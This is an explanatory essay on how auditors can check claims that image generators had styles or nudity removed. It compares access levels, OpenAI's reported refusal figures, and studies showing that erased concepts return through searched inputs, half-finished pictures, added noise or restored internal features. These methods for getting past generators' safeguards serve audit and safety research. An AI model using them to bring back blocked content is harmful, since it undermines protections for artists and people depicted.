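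The test supports the conclusion that the generator still responded to the illustrator's name between 1 and 3 March. Using her name in place of an invented one raised the share of direct requests that returned her style from 3% to 26%.

It does not support this one: "The company never changed the generator's weights."

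## What developers' records and deeper access can settle

The tester in the last example found that the generator still responded to the illustrator's name, but couldn't find out whether the company had ever changed the weights, because the evidence for that is inside the company. A company could easily share a log of which filter acted, but few would hand over the weights. A tester has to choose what to ask for based on the claim being tested.

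| Further evidence | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's published results for each layer | Output and refusal claims on the developer's own prompts. Can refute a weights claim if the results cover pictures from before filtering | Other prompts, and whether the developer measured correctly |
| Logs that name the layer that acted | Which layer stopped each request | What the generator would have drawn for requests that a layer stopped early |
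| An endpoint (an address for sending requests) with the filters off | How often the generator draws the concept after rewriting | The response to the prompt as typed |
| The generator without filters or rewriter | Whether it responds to a name, on the prompts tried | Inputs that nobody tried |
| The weights, from before and after the change | Whether the company changed them. Can refute even the stronger claims about removal | Proof that no input and no retraining would bring the concept back |
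| The training data | The data claim | What the generator learned from the data |

The evidence about what the generator can do gets stronger from the first row to the weights. The training data comes last because it bears on a different claim.

Casper and colleagues have names for these levels. Grey-box access adds some internal information to black-box access, such as the activity of certain units in the network. White-box access includes the weights and the freedom to retrain them. Outside-the-box access covers documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results. An endpoint with the filters off is still black-box access by these definitions, but the system under test has fewer components.

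### The same requests with more access

Suppose a tester sends 200 requests that name the illustrator (the numbers are invented). The service returns pictures in her style for 6, returns something else for 114, and refuses 80. If the service never silently replaces a picture, the generator produces her style for between 3% and 43% of the requests, depending on how many of the 80 refusals would have been in her style.

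The company then shares its logs, which show that 60 of the refusals came before the generator drew anything and 20 came afterwards. The generator therefore drew 140 pictures, of which between 6 and 26 (4% to 19%) were in her style. If the company also saved the 20 withheld pictures and judges find her style in 15 of them, the total is 21 of 140, or 15%. The logs can't show whether the other 60 requests would have produced pictures in her style, because the generator drew nothing for them.

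With the filters off, the generator produces an image for all 200 requests, and 40 of them (20%) show her style. That rate is an average over the prompts the rewriter passed on. When the tester sends prompts with her name intact straight to the generator, using the same weights, 70 of 200 images (35%) show her style.

If none of the 200 direct prompts had produced her style, the rate for similar prompts would probably be below about 1.5%. That would be good evidence that her style had been removed for prompts that name her, but not for all inputs.

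A special endpoint also has to run the same generator as the public service. To check this, the company could let the tester set the same starting noise on both and send some harmless prompts that no filter or rewriter affects. If both run the same diffusion model, each prompt should produce two nearly identical pictures.

### What OpenAI's cards report

OpenAI's published results are the only evidence in the table that most outsiders will get. In its September card for Images 2.5, OpenAI gives these outcomes for adversarial prompts about sexual content:

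| Model | Safe picture | Blocked | Violating picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5, Sunburst | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Images 2.5, Flare | 14.5% | 84.5% | 1.04% |
| Images 2.0, as a baseline | 10.4% | 87.6% | 2.07% |

The smallest test set that fits all nine percentages has 193 prompts. If the set was that size, Sunburst returned 20 safe pictures and one violating picture, and the safeguards blocked the other 172 requests.

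The evidence here suggests that the ability was not removed from the generator. The violating picture is the most direct evidence. One picture is weak evidence when an automated grader chose the label, but Flare apparently produced two and Images 2.0 four. OpenAI also writes that the new version's "heightened realism" could "absent safeguards" allow more convincing deepfakes, including sexual imagery. It would have little reason to warn of this if the generator had lost the ability to make them.

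In every other category, Sunburst answered between 73% and 90% of the adversarial prompts with a safe picture, but it blocked nearly nine in ten of those for sexual content. If OpenAI had relied on removal here, it could have let most of those requests through and returned pictures of clothed people. This suggests that OpenAI relies on blocking, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI also used removal, because a cautious company might keep strict filters in front of a generator that no longer needed them.

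OpenAI's definition of a block covers every stage, so how much the 89.1% shows about the weights depends on where the blocks happened. If all 172 blocks came before image generation, the generator drew only 21 pictures, and one of them (about 5%) broke the policy. If all 172 came after generation and were correct, the generator drew 193 pictures, and 173 of them (about 90%) broke the policy.

OpenAI describes the pictures in the last column as ones that "would not have been blocked by the safety stack", which hints that it generated every picture first and applied the safeguards afterwards. It tested Images 2.0 that way in April and reported what each layer caught, but the September card combines the layers' results. Four counts would recover most of the missing information: requests stopped before generation, violating pictures withheld, harmless pictures withheld, and violating pictures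 shown.

From Images 2.0 to Sunburst, the number of violating pictures that reached the user fell by three, the number of blocked requests rose by three, and the number of safe pictures stayed at 20. This looks more like a better filter than a less capable generator, but chance could easily explain a difference of three. OpenAI's paired test, which uses only the prompts where the two models' outcomes differ, could not give a p-value below 0.25 here.

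Even separate figures for each layer would need careful interpretation, because a filter's catch rate depends on the pictures used to test it. OpenAI reported in 2023 that DALL-E 3's final racy classifier caught 93.9% of the racy pictures from its early trial, up from 73.5% for the baseline classifier. On a harder set of 64 pictures, many of which had only a small offensive area, the rate rose from 1.6% to 78.1%. The improvement would seem modest if only the results from the early trial were known.

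In the September card, OpenAI also describes a test that comes closer to measuring ability. It asked the Images 2.5 models to answer biology and cybersecurity questions inside a picture, with their working written out, and graded only the final answer. A similar test of whether the generator can draw a given style or a nude, if run with the filters off, would give better evidence of what the weights can produce than the outcome table does.

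### What the weights revealed in open models

Researchers with access to a generator's weights have repeatedly found concepts that an earlier method was supposed to have erased. Most of the detailed evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open diffusion model from 2022.

Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, examined seven methods for erasing concepts from text-to-image generators. Without changing the erased generators' weights, they searched automatically for inputs that would bring the concept back. For ten kinds of object, such as a church or a golf ball, a classifier recognised the object in an average of 77.9% of the original generator's pictures. After erasure, the average fell to between 0.04% and 28.6%, depending on the method. The inputs found by the search raised it to between 40.3% and 79.5%.

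Pham and colleagues suspect that the methods for removing concepts from a generator were in effect filtering inputs. An edit that works this way breaks the link between the word "church" and the picture of a church but leaves the rest of the generator's information about churches in place. A tester who sent only ordinary prompts would mistake this filter inside the weights for removal.

Two of the seven methods only steer the generator during sampling and leave its weights unchanged, so their high recovery rates (76.2% and 79.5%) are unsurprising. The other five still averaged between 40.3% and 60.1%.

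Pham and colleagues tested the objection that a powerful enough search could make a generator draw something it had never learned. They tried the search on concepts that were probably missing from Stable Diffusion's training data, and they trained two small generators on handwritten digits, one without a particular digit. In both cases, recovery worked significantly worse when the generator had seen little or nothing of the concept.

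The objection still partly applies. In a survey of 50 people, the recovered pictures scored higher than the original generator's pictures for matching an artist's style. The search used example pictures of the style, so some of the resemblance may have come from those examples.

In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) distinguish between avoidance, where an erasure method makes the generator steer away from a concept it could still draw, and destruction, where the concept itself becomes unlikely. They applied seven methods to ten objects and three art styles, then tested each result with several probes. These included searching for an input that would still produce the concept, having the erased generator finish a picture that the original had begun, and adding extra noise while the generator worked. The figures are the share of pictures in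 which a classifier recognised the concept, which was about 78% for the original generator.

| Erasure method | Ordinary prompt | Searched input | Finishing a picture | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
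| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

All seven methods give similar results on ordinary prompts. A tester using a direct endpoint with the filters off would see roughly these results, and could not tell from them that UCE fails the other probes while gradient ascent mostly withstands them.

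The probes also give different results. STEREO resisted the searched inputs almost as well as any method, but produced the concept 21.2% of the time when given a half-finished picture. Lu and colleagues found cases where only the extra noise brought an individual concept back. An auditor who ran only one probe could have passed several of these generators.

The three methods whose erasure held up best did worst in the last column, which measures how well the generator still draws concepts that nobody tried to erase. A company with a commercial product therefore has a strong reason to choose a lighter edit, or to leave the weights alone and add a filter.

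The newest of these studies, *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026), compares activity inside generators before and after erasure, using six methods and 13 concepts. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which describes a network's activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. They picked out features that responded less to the concept after the edit, restored some of the lost activity while the edited generator ran, and counted how often the concept came back. As a control, they did the same with random features.

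Nudity returned in 48% to 77% of the test pictures, depending on the method, compared with 6% or less with random features. Most objects also came back often, but most artists' styles did not. Monet's never returned, and Van Gogh's and Kirchner's reached 15% at most. Seurat's was the exception, at 55% to 94%, perhaps because dots of colour are easy to restore and detect.

These rates somewhat overstate how well the procedure works, because Shi and colleagues ran two versions of it for each case and their table shows the stronger result. Some of the successes had only the texture or a part of the concept. The zero for Monet is also less impressive than it looks, because the detector recognised his style in only 47% of the original generator's pictures.

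### What the weights leave open

A recovered picture doesn't prove that the edited generator still held the concept. Shi and colleagues restored features taken from the original generator, and they acknowledge that the edited one may have built the concept out of what they supplied. *TINA+* (2026) raises a similar doubt about probes that work backwards from a target picture, because they may find a route that the generator would never take by itself. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) addresses this by also measuring how likely the starting noise is. A generator that had really lost the concept of a church should need very unusual noise to draw a good one. Earlier erasure methods also failed by this standard across many categories.

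Failure to recover a concept is ambiguous because another probe might succeed. Shi and colleagues limit each null result to the features they restored and the strength they used. They did not recover Monet, but a different probe might, as one did with churches for Lu and colleagues.

The best check is to run the same probe on a generator that never learned the concept. For a commercial generator, that would require training a second one from scratch, which is hardly practical. A more practical control would be to test the probe on a style the generator can't know, such as that of a volunteer's unpublished drawings. If the probe "recovers" that style as easily as the illustrator's, the probe is supplying the style, not the generator.

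The same control would help in tests of robust removal, which measure how much retraining brings the concept back. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reports that erased knowledge re-emerged when researchers retrained networks on unrelated material, and that the weights tended to move back along the path the erasure had taken. Those were small networks that had learned logical formulas, so the result may not hold for image generators, but it is a reason to include unrelated pictures when retraining them for these tests.

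To use the method of Shi and colleagues, an auditor needs the model's weights from both before and after the change. Comparing the two copies also shows whether the company changed the weights at all, which the illustrator's tester could not determine. If the weights differ, the auditor still has to find out what the change did.

No amount of access can determine where a style begins and ends. Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh's style from a model should also erase the related style of Edvard Munch. The company and the illustrator would have to settle a question like this before anyone examined the weights, or they could argue about the result indefinitely.

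It is also unclear how far these findings apply to current closed services. The GPT Image models, at least as OpenAI described the first of them, don't generate images by removing noise, so some of the probes would need replacing. OpenAI also doesn't claim in its cards to have used any of these erasure methods. The experiments mainly show that a generator can pass tests with every ordinary prompt and still retain the concept, so a company that claims erasure should be asked which probes it ran.

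### What the training data can show

An auditor checking a developer's claim about its training data can't rely on the developer's filters. Pham and colleagues cite a study that found many offensive pictures in the LAION-400M collection had passed the standard filters. Casper and colleagues cite audits that found sexual material, hateful material and depictions of child abuse in widely used datasets, which the datasets' users had overlooked.

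Random sampling is of limited use for ruling out rare content in a training set. If an auditor checks 3,000 random pictures from a set of a billion and finds no nudity, about 0.1% of the set, or a million pictures, could still contain it. The auditor would do better to search with a classifier set to flag far too many pictures, check the flagged ones by hand, and plant known examples to measure how many it misses. For an illustrator looking for her own work, searching the captions for her name is a sensible way to start, although it would miss copies that don't name her.

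### The argument over access

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need white-box and outside-the-box access even when the public will only have black-box access. With the weights, an auditor can search for failures systematically instead of guessing at prompts, and can retrain the model to look for dormant abilities. Studying the model's internals may provide some evidence that an ability is absent, which no finite number of queries can do without further assumptions. Documents and data help the auditor decide where to look.

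Some developers doubt that auditors need any of this. Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google's view seems about right for checking claims about a system's outputs, but wrong for claims about its weights. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* leaves open which situations call for more than black-box access, but a company's claim to have changed its weights seems to be one of them.

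The most serious objection to deeper access is security, because stolen weights can't be recalled. But the weights don't have to leave the company's servers. Auditors could send their analyses through a research interface that runs them on the model and returns only the results, which Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access. They could also develop their probes on a mock model and have the company run them on the real one. Or they could work on site in a secure room, much as more than 300 International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities. On-site work answers the objection better than remote work does, because Casper and colleagues concede that some innocent-looking results could let an auditor reconstruct the weights, and that nobody has yet designed an interface that is both flexible and safe.

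Developers also worry about trade secrets, such as where their data came from. Financial auditors see comparable secrets but are kept reasonably discreet by contracts, training and independence rules. AI companies already run a larger risk with their own staff, whom competitors regularly try to hire. But without help from the law, a company may not be able to hold a visiting auditor to its rules as firmly as it holds an employee. An auditor checking a claim about data may not need to see much, because the company could run an agreed search under supervision and release only the counts and the flagged pictures.

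An unfiltered generator, or a published method for recovering a concept, could help people make harmful pictures. The seriousness of this risk depends on the concept. Testing for an illustrator's style without filters carries little risk. For sexual imagery, auditors can publish success rates and withhold the inputs that worked. For child sexual abuse material, the legal limits on testing apply whatever access the company offers. Not testing also carries a risk, because anyone who steals the weights gets the generator without its filters, and the company should know beforehand what the generator can produce.

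Casper and colleagues think deeper audits would give developers more credibility, but they expect developers to limit access unless the law requires it. A company that really had removed a style from its generator would gain the most, because it gets no credit for that harder work until someone examines the generator itself.

### Precedents for deeper access

OpenAI gave outsiders limited extra access in 2023. According to OpenAI, the red teamers who tested DALL-E 3 used both the API and ChatGPT, which in some cases had different safeguards and could give different results. Outside testers would want to compare the two routes in this way. But OpenAI published examples only from ChatGPT and did not specify which safeguards differed, so readers can't use the comparison.

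More recently, in April 2026, OpenAI tested Images 2.0 by grading pictures from before filtering. OpenAI ran this test itself, but an independent evaluator could repeat the design with its own prompts and grader.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, goes further on paper. In its *Safety & Security Chapter* (web copy hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk), signatories promise that once a model is on the market, they will give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable version and to the version with "the fewest safety mitigations" for the risk in question. Companies can provide this access through an API, on their premises, on their own hardware or by publishing the weights. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow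 the rules, and can normally delay the evaluators' findings by no more than 30 business days.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the code's appendices on evaluations call for outside evaluators to get adequate access, which may include a model's internal activity and gradients, along with information such as the system prompt, relevant training data and past test results. This would cover most of the evidence in the table at the start of this section. A company can do without outside evaluators if it has shown that the model is as safe as a comparable one, or if it can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts.

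Signatories must also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, comparing its risks with safeguards in place to its risks when testers draw out everything it can do. For an image generator, this comparison would be close to the layer-by-layer results that the September card lacks, but the public may never see the report.

This applies only to models that pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk. The European Commission says a small number of companies provide them, and the people who led the drafting assumed between 5 and 15. The chapter specifies four such risks: loss of control, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It mentions child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images only as examples that companies should consider when looking for further risks. Evaluators get the version of a model with the least protection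 against a particular systemic risk, so a company could switch off its biological safeguards for them and leave its nudity filters running.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, including by requesting access to a model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). This power could eventually give a regulator the access that an outside tester lacks. It probably won't help the illustrator soon, because the risks named in the safety chapter don't include imitating an artist's style, and her tester would still have to ask the company.
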